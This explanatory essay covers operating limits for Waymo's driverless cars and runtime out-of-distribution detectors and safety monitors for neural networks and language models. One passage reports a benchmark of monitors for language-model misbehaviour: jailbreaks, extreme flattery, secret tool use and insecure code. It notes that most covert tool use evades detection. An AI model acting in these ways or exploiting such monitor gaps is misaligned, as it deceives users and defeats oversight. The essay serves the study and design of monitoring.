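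On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where and when flooding was likely. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles without bringing them into a workshop. The interim remedy was the tighter operating limits, which every car already had.

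Waymo cars got stuck in floods again on November 18, and several caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but did not pause service until about 11 a.m. One car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo had aimed the April limits at faster roads, so they may not have covered these city streets.

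ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped service across the region before the next storm, at 4 a.m. on November 23, citing predictions of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. A regional pause cancels many trips on streets that stay dry, but it means no car has to estimate the depth of the water in front of it.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 3,871 vehicles and attributes the events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other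 freeway hazards, or both.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more help from remote staff. It began updating the cars on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban became public on November 17, and Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other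 markets. The DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The recall documents list eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, points out that the last three happened after a November 6 software update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the freeway recall, and it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

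### Limits that a car can check

An operating limit works only if something can detect a breach. "No closed lanes" was of little use while the cars often failed to recognise closed lanes. "No freeways" is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map. After the autumn failures, the DMV and Waymo resorted to the freeway ban, which the cars could check, although it ruled out a large number of trips. If, hypothetically, one freeway trip in 1,000 meets a closed lane, the ban cancels 999 ordinary trips to prevent that one. A length cap on a chatbot similarly rejects all long contracts because nobody can tell in advance which ones the model will misread.

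The car also has to respond correctly when it reaches the limit. In April, the car detected the water and kept going. A company therefore needs to test the whole sequence from detection to safe stop, because the car would have passed a test of its sensors alone.

### Hazards inside the permitted conditions

A car can encounter a hazard while all of its stated operating conditions are met. In May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones on freeways that Waymo permitted them to use, where only some lanes were closed. A company could exclude construction zones from its operational design domain, but the car would still have to recognise a zone that road workers had set up an hour earlier.

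Some hazards are too common to exclude from a car's operating conditions. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Avoiding school buses would mean staying off many streets at school times. The software update doesn't seem to have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the update.

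The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision at a junction. A Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The road, speed and weather could all have been within the car's operating limits.

None of the closed-lane events in the November recall caused a collision or an injury. Potter also reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, stricter limits could make some trips more dangerous by sending passengers to human drivers. Whether the freeway ban improves safety overall depends partly on how passengers travel instead.

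### Operating conditions and interface guards

An ODD and an interface guard both restrict a system to conditions in which someone has tested it, but they do so differently.

| | Driverless car with an ODD | Chatbot with an interface guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the limits describe | Road, speed, weather, light, place | Length, language, format and media type of a message |
| What a check can use | Map, positioning, rain sensor, forecast, cameras | Usually only the message |
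| When a breach can occur | At any point in a trip | When a message arrives |
| Response to a breach | Hand over or stop safely | Refuse, or use a fallback |
| Who approves wider limits | In California, the DMV | Usually the operator |

The rain sensor keeps working when mud covers the camera, but a language identifier reads the same text as the AI model, so unusual text can mislead both. A separate record of what type of scanner was used could have shown that the black-and-white scan, on which an 8 looked like a 3, came from an unfamiliar device.

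The guard's task is easier in other respects. The guard can inspect a complete message before the model runs, and the message doesn't change during the inspection. The guard needs a margin for errors in counting tokens, but it doesn't have to allow for a delay like a driver's takeover, during which the car travels 290 metres.

Refusing a question is also simpler than stopping a car. A customer whose contract question is declined by a chatbot loses only some time, though a bare refusal could be dangerous for someone in a crisis. A stopped car is an obstacle for everyone behind it, as drivers at Oak and Cole Streets found. The difference is smaller when a language model works as an agent. If an agent cancels a customer's old contract and then opens a document its guard rejects before it has started the new one, stopping at once could leave the customer with no service. The company should either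 have the agent check all the documents before it cancels anything, or give it a tested way to undo the cancellation or hand the unfinished task to a person.

### What carries over to language models

The most useful idea to borrow is to check conditions outside the message. The support company knows each customer's country, product and contract date, so a guard could reject questions about contracts from countries whose consumer law the tests did not cover. The guard could also check the date on the refund policy and, if the policy has changed since the last test, suspend refund answers until someone retests them. That would catch a concept shift that can't be detected from the question alone.

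Operators can also tighten limits first and look for a fix afterwards, as Waymo did. A company that finds its chatbot misreading photographed pages can switch off photo uploads the same day. Deciding when to switch them on again is harder. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing its June update, and within five months its cars were entering closed lanes again. A stricter test would have required the cars to handle about 300 representative encounters with closed lanes without error before carrying passengers on freeways. That is enough to make an error rate above 1% unlikely.

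Collecting that evidence means running the system beyond its public limits. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The support company could similarly let its chatbot draft answers to rejected requests while staff write the real ones, then have staff compare the two without showing customers the drafts. The company would also avoid the problem NHTSA raised about test tracks, because it can run its model without the guard, which outside testers with access only to the public chatbot can't do.

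Physical measurement carries over to text much less well. Engineers know that fog shortens a sensor's range and that water reduces grip, so they have good reasons to include visibility and rain in an ODD, and they have instruments to measure both. They have no comparable set of known factors that make a text difficult. In Jain and Velingker's tests, for example, scattered near misses in a list brought every model's score close to zero but left the list's length, language and format unchanged.

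## Detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time

An interface guard checks only the properties that someone has thought to measure, and nobody has a complete list of what makes a text or a scanned page difficult. An OOD detector works without such a list. Its developer gives it examples of familiar inputs, and it scores each new input by how much it differs from them. The support company, whose tests covered only billing, might use one to catch a question about liability clauses that would pass every rule about length, language and format.

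### From examples to a threshold

Nearly all detectors work the same way, as Guérin and colleagues point out. The developer passes the training data through the model, records some numbers for each example, and uses those numbers to fit a description of normal inputs, usually without any examples of unfamiliar ones. At run time, the detector computes the same numbers for each new input, scores them against the description, and rejects the input if the score falls beyond a threshold.

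*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a simple way to set the threshold. The developer decides what share α of familiar inputs the detector may reject by mistake, sorts the scores of n familiar reference examples from most to least familiar, and puts the threshold at position n × (1 − α). With 3,000 test questions and α = 5%, the threshold is the score of the 2,850th question. The detector will then reject roughly 5% of familiar inputs, but the developer can't tell from this calculation how many unfamiliar inputs it will catch, because the calculation uses only familiar ones.

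The recorded numbers can come from the input itself, the model's internal activations or its output. For the black-and-white scan on which an 8 looked like a 3, counting the shades in the input would have been enough. The tested pages contained many shades, and the scan had only two. But someone would have had to think of counting shades, and guards have the same difficulty. Most published detectors instead use numbers that the network computes anyway.

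### Scores that read the output

A classifier computes a raw number, called a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits fᵢ(x) into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed scoring each input by the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class, called the *maximum softmax probability*. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input. Taken at face value, this probability is a poor measure of confidence. Given random noise, their classifier of handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it predicted. Real digits usually scored even higher, though, so the score separated digits from noise fairly well. Its *AUROC*, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar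 one, was 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The score works less well when the unfamiliar inputs are close to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a program trained on newspaper articles to label parts of speech. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blog posts, which are more like newspaper text. A liability question in a stream of billing questions is probably closer to the blog post case.

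Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it throws away their overall size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information by computing an *energy*:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a constant, usually 1. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another has 5, −3 and −4. The largest softmax probability is 99.95% for both, but the energies are about −10 and −5. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph had a softmax score of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an unfamiliar one had a softmax score of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

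With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, switching from softmax to energy cut the share of unfamiliar images that got through from 51% to 33%, averaged over six collections. However, energy had a lower AUROC than softmax on two of the collections, pictures of textures and of house numbers. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes have larger logits than others whatever the input, so a high energy may reflect the class rather than anything odd about the image. To correct for this, TriScore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

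### Scores that read the model's internals

The last hidden layer of a network represents each input as a list of numbers, e(x), often called its features. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far this list lies from the nearest class average, relative to how much the training data spread in that direction:

d²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features vary and how they vary together. The chemists' leverage is a rescaled version of this distance that uses a single average for all the data. In the earlier example, the molecule at (1, 9) lay 9.8 standard deviations from the centre. Separate class averages also help with gaps in the data. If the two clusters of molecules belonged to different classes, a point midway between them would be far from both averages, so the detector would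 reject it.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class at every layer of the network and combines the results. The method works best if the features of each class form one roughly oval cluster.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) makes no assumption about shape. It scales each feature list to length 1, giving z, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

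r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The developer has to store a feature list for every reference example, but modern search software can find the neighbours within milliseconds, even among billions of images.

A *box monitor* goes back to simple ranges, applied to the network's neurons instead of the input. For each neuron i in a chosen layer, the developer records the lowest and highest value in the training data and adds a small margin δ:

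[minᵢ − δ, maxᵢ + δ]

The monitor rejects an input if any neuron's value falls outside its range. *Outside the Box* (2019) builds the boxes separately for each class, using only training examples that the network classified correctly. Boxes have the same empty corners as the chemists' range checks. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) discusses shapes that could fit more tightly, but uses boxes because they need little memory to store and little computation to build and check. Developers can reduce the empty space by grouping similar examples and drawing a smaller box around each group.

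| Score | What it reads | What the developer stores besides any threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | Nothing |
| Energy | Logits, before they become probabilities | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | Class averages and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | Internal features | A feature list for every reference example |
| Boxes | Internal features | Two limits per neuron for each class |

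All five scores depend on the features the network learned in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without the features that separate cats from dogs, so its activations for cats and dogs largely overlapped, and a better formula cannot recover information that the activations don't contain.

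Larger models learn more features, which improves detection, but only slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features labelled as coming from familiar or unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have these labels. On a hard test set, even the largest model they tried had more than 5% error.

They also object to using these scores to detect covariate shift at all. Developers design and train networks to give the same answer when lighting, position or image quality changes. If this works, such changes barely affect the network's output, so scores computed from the output are poor at detecting them. A network trained to ignore scanner differences, for example, might give the black-and-white scan a confident "3" and a normal energy.

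### Perplexity and embeddings

*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that many of these methods assume a classifier. A language model has no list of classes for whole requests. In the paper's example, a model trained to summarise news is given a recipe. The model can produce fluent text about the recipe, but its confidence about each next word is weak evidence of whether it should be summarising recipes.

The commonest score for text is *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a language model finds a sequence of N tokens:

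PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found a high correlation between perplexity and counts of word sequences in the training data of OLMo, an open model. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a model's original training data cover a text.

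The support company needs to know whether a text resembles its own tests. A general model's perplexity will be low for a liability question in plain English, because the question resembles ordinary web text. The company would have to train a second model on its test questions and use that model to measure perplexity.

A fluent request on a new subject can have a normal perplexity, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After "limitation of", for example, the word "liability" is easy to predict. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens, which can hide a few improbable ones. Suppose a request has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, which gives a perplexity of 2.0. If five of those tokens instead had a probability of 0.1%, the perplexity would rise only to 2.3. A harmless message in slightly unusual English, with a probability of 40% for every token, would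 have a perplexity of 2.5. Any threshold low enough to flag the request with five improbable tokens would also reject the harmless message.

Instead of perplexity, a detector can use *embedding distance*. A neural network turns the whole text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the detector measures the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance from this embedding to those of the reference texts. This captures the subject better than perplexity does, but a single embedding can hide a short unusual passage in a long text, so *AP-OOD* uses information from the individual tokens.

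In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on whole conversations. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe conversations, but left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of its training data. They then added OOD detectors to see how much more of this misbehaviour the combination caught. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

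| Unsafe conversations caught | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Secret use of software tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure program code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

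With both detectors together, the average was 45.7%. Perplexity did better than Mahalanobis distance on flattery, which affects many words in an answer. Deception about tools affects only a few tokens, so averaging over the whole answer diluted its effect on perplexity. The gains took little compute, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters plus detectors did at least as well as a classifier alone with about 20 times as many. Most of the insecure code and secret tool use still went undetected, though these failures also look normal to a user.

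Feng and colleagues also translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, while the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged 7.6%. Adding examples this way reduces false alarms, but it lets the detector accept Swahili without evidence that the model handles it well. Even if the model answered all 20 conversations correctly, its error rate in Swahili could still be about 14%, and the detector would already be letting most Swahili through. A company that adds examples to its detector should first test the model on that kind of input, just as it would before adding a language to a guard's list.

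### A bound on off-subject answers

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, check the answer instead of the request, and prove a limit on how often the system can give any particular off-subject answer. Besides the main model L, the deployer trains a small *guide model* G only on text about the permitted subject. When L proposes an answer y to a prompt x, the system compares how likely the two models find that answer. It returns y only if

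log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, after which the system declines to answer. For the whole system M, this guarantees that for every possible prompt x:

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

An answer y passes the check only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so a single attempt returns y with at most that probability, and T attempts return it with at most T times that probability. G doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attacker can't raise this limit by rewording the request.

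In an illustration from Emde and colleagues, L assigns a probability of 10% to each token of a 20-token answer. G assigns each token 5% if the answer is on-subject and 1% if it is off-subject. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of L's probability to G's is then 1 per token for the on-subject answer and 3.3 for the off-subject one, so a threshold of k = 2 accepts the first and rejects the second. Whatever the prompt, a system allowed a single attempt would return the off-subject answer with a probability of at most 2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

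The inequality holds for any guide model, but it is useful only if G assigns very low probability to off-subject answers. The deployer also needs the main model's token probabilities, which not every hosted service provides. The most important restriction is that the bound covers only one specific answer at a time. The probability of getting any off-subject answer at all is a sum over too many possible texts to compute. Emde and colleagues instead report ε, the highest bound for any answer in a test set of off-subject answers.

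They tested the method on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide model of 184 million parameters. The main model alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The system scored 66.7% with ε at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰, because it declined more correct answers as ε shrank. They estimate that a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹, so it would lose substantial accuracy. It may need an even smaller ε, since the bound applies to each forbidden answer separately and the probabilities of many such answers could add up.

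The guide model is not given the question, so it can also pass an answer that only appears to be on-subject. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that correctly replies "Once a year" to a question about tax returns. The same reply to "How often should I shower?" would probably pass too. The check also does not show whether an on-subject answer is correct. A guide model trained on contracts would assign about the same probability to "3 weeks" and "8 weeks" as notice periods.

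### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An operator wants to reject wrong answers, but an unfamiliar input is only a sign that the answer may be wrong. Guérin and colleagues measured how reliable this sign is. They took three collections of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine kinds of unfamiliar images. Three kinds showed objects from new classes, three were distorted (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three contained tiny changes designed to fool the network. They ran 54 experiments, using two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, on each of the 27 resulting datasets.

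The perfect OOD detector that they simulated typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors even for new classes, where it did best.

The share of errors that a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches depends heavily on how many such images are in the test. Suppose a network is right on 93.7% of 10,000 familiar images, and so makes 630 errors. If the test adds 10,000 images from new classes, on which every answer is wrong, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If it adds only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. A support desk whose customers mostly ask familiar questions is closer to the second case, so even a perfect detector would miss most of the errors there.

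False alarms depend on how the images differ from the training data. Rejecting an image from a new class is always justified, because the network has no correct answer to give. But the network still classified a considerable share of the distorted or attacker-altered images correctly, and the perfect detector rejected those too.

The brightness test shows why a better definition of "unfamiliar" would not solve this. Accuracy fell at every step as the images became brighter, and nothing in the images marks the point where they stop being familiar. A detector that rejects everything at the second step, where accuracy was 55%, discards about 1.2 correct answers for each error it catches, compared with about 0.6 at the third step, where accuracy was 38%. The right threshold depends on how harmful errors and rejections are, which the training distribution does not determine.

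Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: softmax probability, energy, versions of both that cap unusually high activations, Mahalanobis distance, and boxes. Boxes clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A developer who chose a monitor from published OOD results could therefore easily pick the wrong one for catching errors. For every monitor except boxes, the experimenters used the best possible threshold for each dataset. An operator would not know that threshold in advance, so these monitors would probably do worse in practice.

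A monitor can be improved with almost no extra effort by fitting it only to the training examples that the network gets right. Networks get a few of their own training examples wrong, and a monitor fitted to all the data treats these as normal. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, a simple box monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at 68%.

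### Whether detection can be learned at all

Some of these difficulties would remain with unlimited data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) study when an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can get close to the best achievable detector. They derive a condition that must hold for this to be possible, and prove that it is impossible in some settings.

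The best rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs can depend on how those inputs are distributed. Suppose each input is a single number, and familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If unfamiliar inputs are as common as familiar ones and follow the same curve centred on 2, the best rule is to reject everything above 1. If they are centred on −2 instead, the best rule is to reject everything below −1. The familiar examples are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule to use.

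Developers can try to avoid the choice by modelling the familiar data accurately and rejecting improbable inputs, but this can work less well than using a badly wrong model. Li and colleagues show this with the same bell curves, with the unfamiliar one centred on 2. An accurate model gives −1.5 a lower probability than 1, so the detector ranks −1.5 as more suspicious, although 1 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. This detector's AUROC is 86%, compared with 92% for one using a badly wrong model that ranks larger numbers as more suspicious. A good detector needs to compare how probable an input is under both distributions, and the developer has only the familiar one.

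The obstacle disappears if no unfamiliar input can look like a familiar one, because enough data would eventually show exactly which region familiar inputs occupy. Fang and Li argue that the assumptions behind some of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in several practical scenarios.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learning, in which one amount of data is enough for every problem of a given type, from non-uniform learning, in which the amount needed can vary with the problem. Several negative results about learnability become positive under the second definition. This fits with detectors often working reasonably well in practice, but it gives a developer little reassurance about any particular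 detector, since nobody can say beforehand how much data will be enough.

### Checking for the features a prediction needs

Most of the scores above flag an input because something about it is unusual. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose checking instead whether the things a prediction should rely on are present. Their network finds the corners of a runway in images from a landing aircraft. EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation, and the researchers consider the third kind of monitoring to be still missing.

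The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues rewrote each patch's numbers as a combination of up to eight *atoms* from a dictionary of 512, each standing for a recurring visual pattern. They compared how often each atom appeared in images from a flight simulator and three providers of aerial or satellite views. They classed atoms that appeared about equally often in all four sources as content, and the rest as style. The content atoms they inspected responded to things like runway edges and threshold markings, while the style atoms responded to textures and rendering quirks. Content atoms carried about 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation.

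The monitor turns the list of active atoms into a probability that the image contains what the network needs:

p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and βⱼ ≥ 0

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if it isn't, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Because b cannot be positive, the probability is at most 0.5 when no atoms are active, and each active atom can only raise it. The monitor needed about 34 of the 512 atoms to reach an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those it selected were content atoms.

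The result is promising, but the test was easy. The images to be rejected were cropped so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame. The test therefore showed that the monitor could detect whether a runway was in the picture. It did not show that the monitor could detect whether the network had located the corners accurately. Valentin and colleagues call the method "out-of-model-scope" detection, but Guérin and colleagues define an input as out of scope when the model gets it wrong, which does not always match what the method detects. A version of the network trained from scratch relied on content atoms almost as heavily (80%) as the version that started from a pretrained network, yet its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the pretrained version.

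The black-and-white scan would probably pass this kind of check too. The page contained a date, a clause and a digit, so the relevant features would all be active, and only the digit was wrong. Valentin and colleagues also note that if all four image sources share a quirk, such as clear skies, the method will wrongly treat that quirk as content. They have tried the method on only one task and one type of network.

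### Detectors compared with interface guards

| | Interface guard | OOD detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Breaches of a stated limit | Any difference that affects the score |
| Cost | Counting, or a small language identifier | From almost nothing (energy) to running a second model (perplexity) |
| Explanation for a rejection | The limit and the value that broke it | Usually just a score |
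| Verifying the check | Exact for length and file type, by testing for language | Mostly by testing |

Detectors can catch far more than limits on length and language, including changes of subject, but it is harder to predict which inputs they will catch. The company knows that its length limit will stop every 200-page contract, whereas a detector might stop most liability questions but miss those that resemble billing questions.

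The energy score takes almost no extra computation because the classifier has already produced the logits. Access is often the larger obstacle. A company that uses a model through a provider's online service usually can't read its internal activations, so it would have to run a separate model to produce embeddings. Even then, the score would depend on the features the separate model represents, which may differ from those that cause errors in the main model.

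A customer who is told that a question scored 9.8 when the limit was 8 can't act on that information, as they could by shortening a document that was over 10,000 tokens. Staff who review the log may not understand the score either. With a box monitor, they can at least see which neuron was out of range, but neurons seldom have a meaning that people would recognise. The output of Valentin and colleagues' monitor is easier to understand, because an engineer can look at pictures of the missing runway markings.

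Guards have their clearest advantage over detectors in verification. A programmer can prove that a length check works for every input, while proofs about detectors cover much less. The bound from Emde and colleagues is one example. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes another, which uses box monitors. Engineers try to prove that no combination of neuron values inside the box can lead to an unsafe output, which is much easier than analysing the whole network for every possible image. At run time, the monitor checks that the values are inside the box. The proof requires a precise definition of an unsafe output, which might exist for a steering angle but hardly for advice about a contract.

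Otherwise developers have to rely on tests, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a rigorous way to design and verify detectors. They criticize their own tutorial for using only pictures of clothes as the unfamiliar images for a digit classifier. The classifier was at least 95% sure that it saw a digit in about 4,000 of the 10,000 pictures. Testing on more collections of images has limited benefit. Li and colleagues found that the features that best exposed one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. Developers can test a detector only on kinds of unfamiliar input that someone has thought of, but its purpose is to catch the kinds that no one has. By contrast, a 10,000-token limit rejects any longer input, whether or not anyone foresaw its contents.

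## Setting thresholds and handling rejected inputs

A stricter detector threshold or guard length limit catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers, so the operator has to measure both. The harm from a rejection depends on the fallback. A customer who reaches a human agent within a minute loses much less than one who gets an error message.

### Three measures of a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that apply to any monitor. In the original version, evaluators must state their safety assumptions. Dario and colleagues use a simpler version that counts every input equally. For each of n test inputs x, f(x) is the model's answer, y is the right answer, and m(x) is 1 if the monitor rejects x and 0 if it accepts it.

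- *Safety gain* is the share of inputs that are errors the monitor rejects: SG = (1/n) × #{f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1}
- *Residual hazard* is the share that are errors the monitor accepts: RH = (1/n) × #{f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0}
- *Availability cost* is the share that are correct answers the monitor rejects: AC = (1/n) × #{f(x) = y and m(x) = 1}

Here # means "the number of inputs for which". SG + RH is the model's error rate without a monitor, and SG + AC is the share of inputs the monitor rejects.

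A monitor that rejects everything has a residual hazard of zero, so that figure means little by itself. Users of the accepted answers care more about how often those answers are wrong:

error rate among accepted inputs = RH / (1 − SG − AC)

The same measures work outside aviation. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies them to a monitor for a car's perception system and counts unnecessary interventions as lost availability.

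### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested their runway finder on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. The model made an error on 20.2% of the images under a strict standard, which required the predicted and true boxes to overlap by at least 70% of their combined area. Many applications require only 50%, which would have given a lower error rate.

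They then added three monitors in series. One checked the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted operating conditions. Another screened for unfamiliar images by rejecting those with extreme brightness, saturation, edge or entropy values (entropy is roughly how varied the pixels are). The last was a box monitor on the model's output layer. In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from the published results in the other three columns.

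| Monitors | Errors rejected (SG) | Errors accepted (RH) | Correct answers rejected (AC) | All rejections | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
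| Operating conditions and model behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors nearly halve the residual hazard, from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. But they do this by rejecting 40.8% of the images, and the error rate among the accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left 59.2% of the errors, or errors on 12.0% of all images. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from answering less often.

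The monitor for unfamiliar images adds nothing to the other two by this standard. Including it raises the share of rejected images from 27.7% to 40.8%, and the model was wrong on about 17.6% of the additional rejected images, the same error rate as among the images the other two monitors had accepted. When each monitor was used alone, the one for model behaviour did best. It caught almost as many errors as either of the others with about half as many rejections.

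Dario and colleagues describe the combined safety gain as nearly the sum of the individual gains. The individual gains add up to 12.7%, and the combined gain was about 76% of that. The combined loss in availability was 83% of the sum of the individual losses.

The monitor for unfamiliar images probably also rejected more than its designers intended. They give 1% as an example of a cut-off for extreme values. Cutting off 1% at each end of all four properties should reject at most about 8% of images like those in training. In the test, the monitor rejected about 18% of images, even among those that had passed the check on position and angles. The new runways may well explain the difference. An operator should therefore measure the rejection rate on fresh data rather than assume it will match the rate on the training set.

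These figures treat each image separately, but an aircraft takes many images during a landing. Consecutive images show the same runway in the same light from nearly the same angle, so long runs of rejections are much more likely than if rejections were independent. With independent rejections, five in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, and the system could rely on its last accepted image until it accepted another. The loss of availability per landing could be higher or lower than the loss per image.

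### The same monitor on damaged images

Dario and colleagues also altered the test images in five ways, such as adding fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so the check on operating conditions could not detect the changes. These results cover only the monitor for unfamiliar images, and the rejection rates are again calculated from the published figures.

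| Images | Model's error rate | Images rejected | Errors accepted, as a share of all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% |
| Gaussian noise, mildest | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
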